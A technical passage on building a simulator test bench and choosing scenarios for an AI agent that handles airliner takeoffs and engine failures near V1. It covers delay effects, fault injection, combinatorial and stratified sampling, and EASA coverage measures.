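Training simulators suit the last stage of testing, when the agent has few faults left and human pilots need to work with it. *Creating Autonomy That Offers a Helping Hand* (ASDNews, 2026) describes a similar progression at Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, where engineers first test pilot-assistance software in a medium-fidelity simulator, then move to higher-fidelity simulators or real aircraft. The accuracy of the flight model limits how useful any of these simulators can be.

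### Connecting to X-Plane

A program can connect to X-Plane as a plugin that runs inside the simulator, through network data packets, or through a web interface. The web interface is the easiest to set up, but X-Plane's reference for it lists two limits that affect takeoff tests.

It sends updates ten times a second. An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² gains about 0.4 knots between updates, so the log could fail to show that a stop began 0.3 knots above the decision speed. A plugin can record every simulation step instead.

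The interface also sends only the values that have changed, so if a reading is missing from an update, the bench has to repeat the previous value. If it treated the gap as a lost sensor, it would show the agent failures that never happened.

X-Plane's graphics can also disturb the timing. According to the X-Plane developers' blog (2017), the program calculates one physics frame for each image it draws and never advances the flight by more than 50 milliseconds per image, so the simulation runs slower than real time below 20 images per second. At 10 images per second, an agent on a separate computer has two real seconds to compute for every simulated second. The tester should compare simulated time with real time in every run and discard any run in which they diverge.

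### Software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing

In software-in-the-loop testing, the agent's program runs on an ordinary computer, which is cheap and lets the tester pause the simulation, speed it up or run hundreds of copies at once. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the program runs on the computer that will be installed in the aircraft, and a test bench feeds simulated signals into that computer's real connections.

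The second method can reveal a processor that is too slow, a message that arrives late or a connection that reverses left and right. The simulation has to run in real time because the flight computer keeps its own clock, so a simulator that slows down when the graphics become demanding is unsuitable.

Dimmig and colleagues found several simulators that support both methods, but much of that support is for small drones and their autopilots. Someone testing an airliner agent may have to build the hardware connection from scratch.

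### What delay costs

While the agent waits for a reading, processes it and sends a command, the aircraft keeps accelerating. If *a* is the acceleration and *t* is the total delay, the speed gained is

Δ*v* = *a* × *t*

At 2 m/s², an aircraft gains about 3.9 knots per second. Suppose the reading is 100 ms old when it reaches the agent, the agent takes 150 ms to respond, and the command takes another 50 ms to reach the brakes. This 300 ms delay makes the aircraft about 1.2 knots faster when the stop begins. Halving the agent's response time would reduce that increase by only 0.3 knots.

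The following table shows the earlier worked example, in which V1 is 136 knots and the runway is 2,300 m long, with different delays. The agent receives the reason to stop exactly at V1.

| Delay | Speed gained | Extra distance | Room left on the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 knots | 0 m | 118 m |
| 300 ms | 1.2 knots | 36 m | 82 m |
| 1 second | 3.9 knots | 122 m | None; the aircraft overruns by 4 m |
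| 3 seconds | 11.7 knots | 377 m | None; the aircraft overruns by 259 m |

These figures are for a delay at full thrust, as after a fire warning. If an engine has stopped, the aircraft gains fewer knots during the same delay.

An agent can allow for a constant delay. If the delay is 300 ms, for example, it could lower its cutoff speed for rejecting the takeoff from 136 knots to 134.8. A varying delay is harder to handle. If the agent usually answers in 300 ms but sometimes takes a second, the average may be only 320 ms, and the tester can learn little about the dangerous runs from it. The log should record the delay of every command, and the tester should repeat the critical scenarios with the longest delay observed.

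In many software benches, the simulator waits for the agent before calculating the next step. This makes runs easy to repeat, but an agent that takes ten seconds to respond does as well as one that responds at once. The bench can correct for this by delaying each command by the amount measured on the real hardware. With a time step of 1/120 second, a 300 ms delay is 36 steps.

### Making runs repeatable

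When an agent fails, the engineer needs to reproduce the failure, change the agent and see whether the change helped. This requires everything else to stay the same.

The simulator's time step should be fixed, because two runs with different steps calculate the forces at different moments, and the small differences can grow. An example takeoff script in the JSBSim manual (2026) sets the step to 1/120 second. An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² gains only about 0.03 knots during one such step. In X-Plane, the step depends on how fast the computer draws each frame, so a tester should expect small differences between runs.

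Turbulence and sensor noise come from random-number generators, which produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same number, called the seed. The log should record every seed. Turbulence, sensor noise and the agent should each have a separate generator. If they share one, a new version of the agent that draws one extra number also changes the turbulence, which makes the comparison with the old version unfair.

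The tester can replay a recorded run by sending the recorded commands to the simulator, which should produce the same flight, or by sending the recorded readings to the agent, which should produce the same commands. If only the second replay differs from the recording, the variation comes from the agent, as is common with language models whose output is partly random. The tester then needs to run each scenario many times, but can still reproduce any single flight from its recorded commands.

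### Engine faults and what the agent sees

A test bench that can only switch an engine off cannot reproduce much of what has misled human crews. The table below describes five faults as they might appear on a twin-engine jet, though the exact readings depend on the engine.

| Fault | Effect on thrust | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of thrust | Falls to almost nothing | Engine speed and fuel flow drop, the nose swings towards the failed engine, and acceleration falls |
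| Partial or slow loss | Falls part of the way, or gradually | One engine's readings drift away from the other's, with a slight swing |
| Fire with thrust intact | None at first | A fire warning, often with normal engine readings and no swing |
| Surge | Drops and may recover, sometimes repeatedly | Engine speed fluctuates, exhaust temperature rises, and the nose may twitch |
| False engine reading | None | One abnormal reading, while the other readings and the aircraft's motion are normal |

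A sudden loss is the easiest to recognise because several signals change together. In the previous section's trace, the aircraft gained 8 knots in the six seconds after the failure, instead of the 23 knots it would have gained at 2 m/s².

With a slow loss, the agent may have to decide before the evidence is clear. JSBSim's scripts can change a value in one step, along a ramp, or by an exponential approach, in which the change is fast at first and then slows. For an exponential loss of thrust from *T*₀ to *T*₁, with time constant *τ*,

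*T*(*t*) = *T*₁ + (*T*₀ − *T*₁) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Suppose an engine's thrust begins to fall from 100% to 40% at 125 knots, with a time constant of five seconds. One second later, the engine still produces 89%. When the aircraft reaches a V1 of 136 knots, about three seconds after the loss began, the engine still produces a little over 70%. The tester has to decide before the test how much lost thrust counts as an engine failure.

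The bench should reduce thrust inside the engine model, not by moving the thrust lever. If it moved the lever, an agent that pushed both levers fully forward would undo the failure.

The noise and vibration of a surge misled many pilots. An agent that receives only engine readings isn't exposed to them, so its success doesn't show that it handles surges better than people do. If the real agent will have a microphone or vibration sensor, the bench has to simulate those signals too.

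To simulate false readings, the bench corrupts the sensor signal without changing the engine. JSBSim's sensor model can add noise, a constant error, a slow drift or a delay, or make a reading fail high, fail low or stick. In the source code of JSBSim (2017), a stuck sensor keeps repeating its previous output. PX4's *Failure Injection*, a guide to an open-source drone autopilot, lists other useful failure types, including intermittent signals and wrong but plausible values. Plausible errors are a harder test than random noise, which an agent can reject with a simple range check.

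A stuck reading can also hide a real failure. If the engine-speed gauge sticks at its takeoff value and the engine then stops, the agent has to detect the failure from the aircraft's swing and loss of acceleration. A good test set includes both false alarms and real failures, because an agent that ignores every unusual reading will pass the false-alarm tests but miss the real failures.

### Triggering the failure

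The tester usually wants the engine to fail at a particular speed, such as 2 knots above V1, so triggering the failure at a set time is unreliable. At 2 m/s², the aircraft reaches 70 m/s (136 knots) after 35 seconds, but if a heavier load cuts the acceleration by 5%, it reaches only 129 knots in that time. The agent should then stop instead of continuing the takeoff as the tester planned, and it may lose marks for doing so.

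X-Plane can trigger a failure by speed directly. Since version 12.4, one file can set the aircraft, runway, weight, wind, surface condition and failures, as X-Plane's *Flight Initialization API JSON structure* describes. XPPython3, a plugin that runs Python scripts inside the simulator, can load the same settings. The failure part of the earlier example would look like this, with the simulator's own name for the right-engine failure filled in:

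```json
"failures": {
  "fix_everything": true,
  "mean_time_between_failures_in_hours": 0,
  "operation_failures": [
    {
      "name": "NAME_OF_RIGHT_ENGINE_FAILURE",
      "status": "fail_at_speed_in_knots",
      "value": 138
    }
  ]
}
```

The first setting repairs any damage from earlier runs, and the zero turns off random failures, which X-Plane's help page for version 11 lists as on by default. FlightGear's failure system is off by default, but not every aircraft supports it fully, according to the FlightGear wiki's *Aircraft failure system*. The tester should confirm that the chosen aircraft responds to each fault.

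The tester also has to check that the trigger uses airspeed rather than ground speed, because V1 is an airspeed. In a 10-knot headwind, an aircraft with an airspeed of 136 knots has a ground speed of only 126 knots. If the scenario includes a faulty airspeed sensor, the trigger should use the aircraft's actual airspeed rather than the sensor's reading, or the engine will fail at the wrong moment. Gusts can push the airspeed above the trigger speed and back below it, so the failure should continue once it starts.

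Thrust takes time to fall after the trigger, so the log should record both the trigger speed and the speed at which thrust has dropped by a chosen amount, perhaps half. The trigger should run inside the simulator, because an outside program that checks the speed ten times a second could start the failure 0.4 knots late, even without network delay.

The agent must not be able to predict the failure. In the AVSIM discussion *How to set up random engine failure*, a pilot describes how instructors in Level D simulators, the highest grade of training simulator, set a failure and its trigger without the crew seeing. An automated test bench can do the same by randomly choosing which engine fails and at what speed, then storing the choice in a file the agent cannot read.

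### Adding a second fault

A fault may stay hidden until another one occurs. A turboprop's autofeather system does nothing in a normal takeoff, so nobody notices a broken one until an engine fails and the propeller keeps creating drag. On a jet, a broken automatic brake matters only when the agent rejects the takeoff.

The tester should run each fault alone before combining them. If the agent handles an engine failure and a stuck airspeed reading separately but fails when both occur, the problem lies in the combination. The order also matters, because an airspeed reading that sticks at 110 knots before the engine fails at 138 knots may lead the agent to reject the takeoff well above V1. If the reading sticks after the engine failure, the main danger is that the agent flies the climb at the wrong speed.

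The second fault needs its own trigger, which can depend on the first fault. For example, the bench might disable the working engine's fire warning two seconds after the other engine fails. A trigger can also depend on what the agent does. For instance, the brakes might fail when the agent first applies them.

### Testing the bench itself

A mistake in the test bench can look like a mistake in the agent. If someone reverses the sign of the rudder command, even a perfect agent will steer off the runway. The tester can find such errors by running simple agents whose results are known in advance, as Yuan and colleagues did to check their tasks.

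The most useful is a reference controller, a short program with fixed rules. It sets thrust, raises the nose at VR, and stops or continues according to the speed at which a failure occurs. To steer, it can use

rudder = −*k*₁*y* − *k*₂*ψ*

where *y* is the distance from the centreline, *ψ* is the heading error, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the controller reacts. Wood and colleagues used the same approach for their own system. They wrote simple controllers for tasks such as reaching a chosen altitude or angle of roll, and checked that the aircraft got there and stayed there.

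The tester then runs worse agents, each with a known flaw.

| Test agent | Scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Normal takeoff | Fails because the aircraft never takes off |
| Reference controller that freezes when the engine fails | Engine failure at 138 knots | Passes the decision criterion but fails on path |
| Reference controller | Normal takeoff, and failures at 60, 120 and 138 knots | Passes every criterion |
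| Reference controller that reacts two seconds late | Fire warning at 130 knots | Fails on timing only |
| Always stops at 100 knots | Normal takeoff | Fails on decision |

The late controller must be tested with a fire warning because the warning leaves thrust unchanged. The aircraft gains almost 8 knots in two seconds and is just above V1 when the stop begins. If the engine failed completely at 130 knots, the aircraft would accelerate more slowly and could still be below V1 when the stop began, so the controller would wrongly appear to be on time.

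If the agent that does nothing passes, something else is controlling the aircraft, perhaps an autopilot left on. If the reference controller fails, the tester should check the units, signs, aircraft loading and criteria before testing any other agent.

Replaying a run should give the same values at every step, not just at the end. With a fixed time step, the same software and the same computer, the values should match exactly. If the time step varies, the comparison needs a small tolerance, such as 0.2 knots for speed and 1 foot for distance from the centreline. The first step at which the runs differ often indicates the cause. A difference that starts at the first gust suggests that the random seed wasn't recorded, while one that starts at the first command suggests that the delay varied between runs.

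Finally, the tester runs the reference controller twice in the same scenario, once with the engine failure and once without. The two traces should match until the failure is triggered and then diverge. If they diverge earlier, the bench has changed something besides the engine. If they never diverge, the bench didn't inject the failure, and every agent tested on that scenario flew a normal takeoff.

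## Choosing which takeoff scenarios to run

Testers can simulate any takeoff they can describe, but they have time to run only a tiny share of the possible ones. To choose, they start from the stated range of aircraft, runway, weather and failure conditions that the agent has to handle, which aviation documents usually call the operational design domain (ODD). Developers have to work out much of the ODD themselves. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part.

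An invented domain for a twin-engine jet might have these thirteen parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Main effect on the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50 to 75 tonnes | Changes acceleration, V1, VR and V2 |
| Centre of gravity | Forward limit to rear limit | A rearward position gives the rudder less leverage |
| Flaps | Three takeoff settings | More flap lowers the takeoff speeds but flattens the climb |
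| Runway length | 1,800 to 4,000 m | Determines how much room a late stop has |
| Runway slope | 2% down to 2% up | Changes acceleration and braking |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered | Changes braking and tyre grip |
| Wind | Up to 30 knots ahead, 10 behind, 25 across | Changes ground speed and pushes the nose sideways |
| Temperature and altitude | −20 to 40 °C, sea level to 6,000 feet | Hot, thin air reduces thrust |
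| Visibility | Clear to fog | Limits what cameras and pilots can see |
| Failed engine | Left or right | Determines which way the nose swings |
| Fault type | The five engine faults described earlier, or none | Determines what the agent can detect |
| Failure speed | Brake release to the initial climb | Determines whether to stop or continue |
| Sensor state | Healthy, noisy or stuck | Changes what the agent knows |

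V1, VR and V2 aren't in the table because the crew calculates them from the other values. If the tester set V1 independently, the scenario could combine values that no real aircraft would have together. If the crew types in the wrong weight and gets the wrong V1 as a result, the tester should enter the mistake as a fault.

Some parameters also limit one another. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), working on collision-avoidance software at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguish physical limits from statistical tendencies in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They remove a combination only if it is provably infeasible or not critical to safety. By that rule, a tester could leave out a 75-tonne takeoff on an 1,800 m runway if the aircraft could never get airborne there, but should keep snow at 3 °C, which is only unusual.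 The tester should also keep a few scenarios in which the aircraft could get airborne but the performance rules forbid the takeoff, because loading errors have put real crews in that position.

### Why a full grid does not work

Ten parameters with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 90 seconds per takeoff, running them all would take about three years in real time, or 22 days on one computer at 50 times real time. The tester would have to repeat all of them after every change to the agent.

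A hundred computers could finish the grid in about five hours, but the grid would still be a poor test. If V1 were 136 knots and the four failure speeds were 40, 80, 120 and 160 knots, no engine would fail within 15 knots of V1. Using 100 failure speeds instead would increase the grid to about 26 million runs, and nearly all the new runs would repeat easy cases.

### Equivalence classes and boundary values

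An equivalence class is a range of values for which the agent should respond the same way. The following classes are for the aircraft in the earlier examples, with VMCG at 110 knots, V1 at 136 and VR at 140. They assume a VEF of 133 knots and a sudden, complete loss of thrust.

| Engine fails at | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Below 110 knots | Stop, and cut thrust quickly because the rudder cannot hold the aircraft straight |
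| 110 to 133 knots | Stop, steering with the rudder |
| 133 to 136 knots | Begin a stop by V1, or continue |
| 136 to 140 knots | Continue, and raise the nose at VR |
| Above 140 knots | Continue, and climb at V2 |

Other faults have other classes. For a minor warning, the important boundary is the airline's threshold of 80 or 100 knots.

One run from each class gives five tests instead of hundreds. This assumes that the agent responds the same way to every value in a class. A rule such as "if speed is below V1, stop" does, but a neural network might respond correctly at 115 and 125 knots and wrongly at 120. The tester should add a few random values to each class and split the class if the results differ. Stefani and colleagues recommend a similar check when a tester merges two parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow.

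Boundary testing places runs just before and just after the point where the correct response changes. Programmers often make mistakes there, such as comparing with ground speed instead of airspeed. Failures at 135.5 and 136.5 knots are only about a quarter of a second apart but require different responses. The tester should set failure speeds as offsets from V1, because V1 changes with weight, runway and weather.

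At VMCG, the correct decision stays the same but the steering becomes harder. The boundary is also less sharp, because a crosswind, a wet surface or a rearward centre of gravity can change the speed at which the rudder becomes too weak. Testing at 10 knots either side of VMCG, as well as 2, allows for that shift. A very light aircraft with V1 only slightly above VMCG needs separate attention, because if an engine fails just after V1, the agent has to continue with barely enough rudder to stay straight.

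The limits of the operating domain are boundaries too. EASA's guidance on machine learning calls for testing edge cases, corner cases and cases outside the domain. An edge case might have the maximum crosswind, and a corner case might combine it with the lightest load and the rearmost centre of gravity. In a case outside the domain, such as a crosswind 5 knots above the limit, the tester mainly wants to know whether the agent recognises that it should refuse the takeoff or hand over to a pilot.

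### Covering combinations

Boundary tests that change one parameter at a time can miss faults that appear only when several change together. A crosswind from the left turns the nose left, because the tail fin acts like a weathervane. A failed left engine also turns the nose left. An agent might handle either one alone but leave the runway when both occur, especially on a wet surface.

A pairwise test set includes every pair of values at least once. With two possible failed engines, two wind directions and two surfaces, there are eight combinations, but four runs contain all the pairs:

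| Run | Failed engine | Wind from | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Dry |
| 2 | Left | Right | Wet |
| 3 | Right | Left | Wet |
| 4 | Right | Right | Dry |

The set leaves out the two worst cases, in which the runway is wet and the wind comes from the same side as the failed engine. Swapping "dry" and "wet" throughout would give another valid pairwise set that includes both. A tester should therefore enter the most worrying combinations by hand and let the program fill in the rest.

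Such a table is a covering array. The book chapter *Combinatorial Testing* defines an array of strength *t* as one that contains every combination of values for any *t* parameters, so a pairwise array has strength 2. The chapter reports a pairwise array of 45 tests for 20 parameters with five values each, which have about 95 trillion possible combinations.

That array also gives an upper limit of 45 pairwise tests for the ten-parameter grid, which has four values per parameter. Deleting ten of the array's columns and replacing each remaining parameter's fifth value with one of its other four leaves all the remaining pairs covered. The grid needs at least 16 tests, because any two parameters already form 16 pairs of values.

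Higher strengths cost more:

| Strength | Combinations to include | Fewest runs that could include them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |

The last column gives mathematical minimum array sizes. Real arrays are usually larger, but a strength-4 array could still be hundreds of times smaller than the full grid.

The case for stopping at a low strength rests mainly on studies by NIST, the US standards institute, of how many conditions had to coincide for software to fail. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was 0 metres and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. A pairwise test can find that fault if it includes suitable values. NIST reports that one or two factors triggered most failures, and it has never seen a failure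 that needed more than six. In several studies, tests of strength 4 to 6 found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

Pairwise testing alone is less dependable. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which it could find 50 to 97 percent of faults. The article also describes a medical-device error that occurred only when four conditions were met at once, including that 31 days had elapsed.

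This evidence applies only partly to takeoffs. It came from medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database and TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system. NIST notes that researchers planted the errors in the TCAS study, while the other faults occurred naturally. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) excludes software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, by the same researchers, limits the claim to variables with a small set of discrete values.

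A covering array combines discrete values, but failure speed is continuous and the events in an engine-out takeoff happen in sequence. If the array includes only failures at 100 and 150 knots, the tests will miss a failure at a V1 between them, however high the array's strength. Testers can reduce these problems by including boundary values and making the order of events a parameter. For example, an airspeed reading could stick before the engine failure, after it or never. Nobody has shown that the six-factor limit holds for neural networks, which don't make decisions through a few explicit conditions.

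Counting combinations from the test plan can also overstate coverage, because an early event may end the takeoff before a later one occurs. Suppose one row pairs an engine failure at 60 knots with a sensor fault just after liftoff. If the agent correctly stops, the aircraft never lifts off and the sensor fault never occurs, so the pair goes untested. The array generator should exclude such rows, and NIST describes an algorithm that accepts constraints of this kind. The tester should then count combinations from the logs, which record only events that occurred.

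### Even sampling and the last two knots before V1

A tester can use Latin hypercube sampling to spread runs across the whole range of many parameters at once, instead of choosing a few values for each. For 300 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 300 slices and uses each slice exactly once. The runs then cover each parameter's range evenly, but many combinations of values remain untested.

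An even spread is poor at testing V1. In the worked example, the aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches V1 after 35 seconds. It takes about 0.51 seconds to gain 2 knots, so it spends about 1.03 seconds within 2 knots of V1. If failure times are spread evenly from brake release until 2 knots after V1, the share that falls in this band is

1.03 / 35.5 ≈ 2.9%

A set of 300 runs would include about nine engine failures, four or five on each side of V1. The other 291 runs mostly test decisions that a simple agent can get right. With only 100 runs, random sampling has an almost one in four chance of placing no failure in the last 2 knots before V1.

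Latin hypercube sampling would keep the count closer to nine, whereas purely random sampling would usually give between 3 and 15. Neither method raises the average. Spreading failures evenly along the runway instead of over time raises it to about 5.7%, still only 17 runs in 300, because the aircraft covers more ground per second when it is moving fast.

The direct remedy is to divide the range into bands and assign each band a fixed number of runs. An agent that fails half the scenarios within 2 knots of V1 and passes all the others would pass about 98.5% of 300 runs if the engine failures were spread evenly across the range, but only 83% if the tester put 100 of those runs in that narrow band. The tester should report each band's pass rate separately, because the overall rate mostly reflects how the runs were divided.

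### Sampling by operational frequency

To estimate how often the agent would fail in service, the tester needs to sample each condition about as often as airlines meet it. Software engineers call this sampling from an operational profile. Such a sample contains many mild days, few storms and almost no engine failures, so it is unsuitable for finding rare faults, such as those that appear only in high-speed rejected takeoffs. The tester can still take weather and loads from the profile while injecting engine failures more often than they occur in service.

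Accident and incident reports are another source of scenarios, and they contain details that a grid would miss. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model access to 205 drone incidents from British accident reports, Wikipedia and NASA's incident-reporting system. The model proposed test scenarios, and a person checked them before they were simulated. The same method could turn the 1989 LaGuardia accident into a test that starts with the rudder trim fully left. However, such collections, like the FAA's count of overruns, leave out most flights that ended harmlessly.

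Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) say in *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* that testers in industry currently write scenarios by hand, and that testing a limited set usually takes several days. Their own program uses a form of adaptive search, choosing new flight actions during the test based on earlier results.

### A plan of 300 runs

The small plan below combines these methods. It would take seven and a half hours to run in real time, or nine minutes at 50 times real time.

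| Group | Runs | How the tester chooses them | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain normal takeoffs | 40 | Latin hypercube over load, runway and weather | Take off |
| Normal takeoffs with a distraction | 60 | Six distractions, each in ten conditions | Take off |
| Engine trouble near V1 | 100 | Ten speeds, two faults and five loads | Depends on the speed |
| Engine failures near VMCG | 40 | Four speeds, two engines and five wind or surface conditions | Stop and stay on the runway |
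| Pairwise array | 45 | All thirteen parameters, with up to five values each | Depends on the scenario |
| Rare cases | 15 | Past accidents and double faults | Set case by case |

The distractions tempt the agent to stop needlessly. For example:

- One exhaust-temperature reading jumps while all other readings stay normal.
- A minor warning appears.
- The nosewheel thumps over the centreline lights.
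- A gust swings the nose.
- One fuel-flow reading drops out for half a second.
- The two airspeed readings differ by less than the airline's tolerance.

Each distraction occurs above the airline's speed threshold for minor faults, and half occur within 5 knots below V1. When the temperature reading jumps, the agent must also receive normal readings for engine speed, fuel flow and acceleration so it can tell the engine is healthy. An agent that receives no sound or vibration cannot detect the thump, so the tester should replace that distraction with another.

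The ten speeds near V1 are 6, 3.5, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 knots below it and 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 knots above it. The assumed VEF lies between the speeds 3.5 and 2.5 knots below V1. Sixty of the 100 runs at these ten speeds are within 2 knots of V1, whereas even sampling would put about nine of 300 runs there. The two faults are a complete loss of thrust and a fire warning with thrust intact, chosen because the aircraft accelerates differently after each. One of the five loads is light enough to bring V1 close to VMCG.

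In the VMCG group, an engine fails at 10 or 2 knots below VMCG, or at 2 or 10 knots above it. The agent should stop every time, so the useful results are how quickly it cuts thrust and how far the aircraft drifts. The five conditions are a calm dry runway, a calm wet runway, a dry runway with a crosswind from each side, and a wet runway with a strong crosswind from the side of the failed engine.

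The pairwise array can stay within 45 runs only if the generator doesn't have to add runs to avoid the forbidden combinations. The rare cases could include the stuck thrust lever from the FAA guide, an aircraft heavier than its crew believes, and an airspeed reading that sticks before the engine fails. An agent with partly random output needs several runs of every scenario, which multiplies the total.

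The plan also needs scenarios that the agent's developers haven't seen. EASA's guidance requires the test data for safety-related machine learning to share no data points with the training data. Under the guidance, improving a model after testing may also invalidate the test data. After a failed test, the tester should reuse the failed scenarios to check the repair but draw new speeds, loads and weather for the next full test. Otherwise the developers may tune the agent to the 300 scenarios.

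### What coverage measures miss

Coverage measures how much a set of tests has exercised. The tester can apply it to the requirements, the operating domain, combinations of values or the agent's own logic.

| Coverage of | What the tester counts | What high coverage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements that at least one run tested | Situations that no requirement mentions |
| Operating domain | Regions that contain at least one run | Faults elsewhere in the same region |
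| Combinations | Pairs or larger groups of values that occurred together | Larger combinations and untested values |
| Agent's rules or code | Rules, states or lines that ran | Rules that the programmer forgot to write |

Requirements coverage is easy to overstate. Every normal takeoff technically satisfies the rule "if an engine fails after V1, never begin a stop", because no engine fails. The tester should count a run toward a rule's coverage only if the rule's condition occurred, so even 10,000 normal takeoffs would not cover this rule.

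If an agent follows explicit rules, the tester can draw its logic as a set of states, such as accelerating, stopping and climbing. Sartaj and colleagues list the states, the transitions between them and pairs of successive transitions as possible targets for testing. The stuck-thrust-lever event would need one of these pairs, from accelerating to stopping and back to accelerating. If the agent has no rule for resuming a takeoff, tests can run every existing rule without revealing that gap.

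Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network's behaviour, which depends on the numbers the network learned. An ordinary network performs the same sequence of calculations for every input, so one takeoff can run every line of its code.

Even in rule-based software, running a faulty line may not expose the fault. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas, in which a fault is exposed only if the faulty code runs, corrupts the program's state and then affects an output. Suppose an error makes the agent use 140 knots instead of 136 as its cutoff for stopping. The faulty line runs in every engine failure, but the agent makes a wrong decision only when the engine fails between 136 and 140 knots.

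### Domain coverage in aviation machine learning

In the second issue of its guidance, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to evaluate a trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". It suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. EASA doesn't fix the size of the boxes, so a developer can raise the coverage figure by making them larger. A box from 100 to 150 knots counts as covered after one engine failure at 105 knots, even though no run has tested a failure at V1.

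Stefani and colleagues tried the box method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their coverage figure is

coverage = relevant boxes with at least one data point / all relevant boxes

Five variables first gave 55,296,000 boxes. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming the other aircraft flies level. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or were too far apart to collide in the time left, which left 76,416. Existing simulations had reached only 2,001 of these boxes, or 2.62%.

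The 1.97 million rows of data made those simulations look more thorough than they were. The rows filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes, and the researchers later removed more than two thirds of the filled boxes as irrelevant. The number of rows in a takeoff log can be misleading in the same way. At 120 steps per second, 300 takeoffs of 90 seconds each produce 3.24 million rows but only 300 scenarios.

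The researchers' claim that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety holds only under their assumptions, because almost all of the reduction came from fixing two variables before they applied any physical limit. A takeoff tester who assumed healthy sensors would get a similarly large reduction but lose the scenarios in which a false reading hides an engine failure. The researchers also stress that a covered box shows only that a test took place there, not that the system behaved correctly.

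A second DLR study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), checks how the simulated data are distributed as well as how much of the range they cover. It compares the data for each parameter with a target distribution. Data on the height difference between the two aircraft filled 89.65% of the boxes, but most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much broader.

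One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* is the target share in each box and *Q* is the share in the data, then

*D* = sum over all boxes of *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

A value of zero means the data match the target exactly. The researchers call values below 0.05 excellent and values of 0.5 or more a failure, though they say these limits are not regulatory. The height data scored 1.04.

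The same calculation works for failure speeds. Suppose the tester wants a third of all engine failures to fall within 2 knots of V1, which is roughly the share in the 300-run plan. Even sampling gives 2.9%, so

*D* = 0.333 × ln(0.333 / 0.029) + 0.667 × ln(0.667 / 0.971) ≈ 0.56

Sampling evenly fails, although both regions contain runs and coverage is therefore 100%. This result depends entirely on the chosen target. If the target were how often failures occur in airline service, the 300-run plan would do badly instead. The DLR researchers acknowledge the same weakness in their height result, because they assumed the broad target themselves and real encounters cluster near small height differences. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V, partly because that measure is less sensitive to empty boxes.

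They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance suggests and which is a standard way to check whether data fit a distribution. With so many rows, it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly. Geometric measures have other faults. One such measure takes the smallest convex shape around all the test points and counts everything inside as covered. Two engine failures at 60 and 150 knots would then count as covering V1, which lies between them.

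The 2024 issue of EASA's guidance covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that extends this to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to operations with no human present. Consultation closed on 12 August. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still called the document a proposal and suggested that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A developer whose agent flies the whole takeoff alone therefore has to work from draft guidance and justify the choice of scenarios case by case.

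### When to stop adding tests

A coverage figure alone cannot show whether a plan has enough scenarios, so the tester can also run the plan on agents with deliberate flaws, as they did to check the bench. One agent might stop for failures up to 2 knots above V1, another might confuse left and right in a crosswind, and a third might ignore fire warnings. If a flawed agent passes, the tester adds a scenario that exposes the flaw.

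An agent that stops for failures up to 0.4 knots above V1 would still pass every run in the V1 group, because the nearest failure above V1 is at 0.5 knots. The tester can accept that gap if the aircraft's airspeed readings are no more accurate than 0.5 knots. If they are more accurate, the plan needs a test point closer to V1.

Before the first run, the tester should write down the conditions for stopping. For the 300-run plan, they could be:

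- Every requirement has had its "if" part come true in at least one run.
- The logs contain every allowed pair of values.
- The plan has exposed every flawed agent.
- Two further batches of 100 fresh scenarios have revealed no new kind of failure.

The last condition is weaker than it looks, because an agent could complete 200 clean runs and still have a failure rate that no airline would accept. If the agent changes, the count of clean batches restarts at zero. If time runs out before testing is complete, the tester should publish a list of the untested combinations with the results, so that the operator can exclude them until someone has tested them.

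## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

The 300-run plan fixes every scenario before the first takeoff. A search program uses the result of each run to choose the next, so it can move towards the conditions in which the agent does worst. It may find failures that the fixed plan misses, but a list of failures does not show how often they would happen in service. To estimate that, the tester must sample scenarios in known proportions, which often takes many runs.

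### Falsification

Falsification is a search for any scenario in which the agent breaks a stated requirement. The program changes the scenario's parameters to make the robustness value (the margin by which a run met or missed the requirement) as low as possible:

1. Run a few scenarios spread across the operating domain.
2. Calculate the robustness of each run.
3. Pick a new scenario close to the worst one so far, or where a model fitted to the earlier results predicts a low value.
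4. Run it and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the robustness falls below zero or the time runs out.

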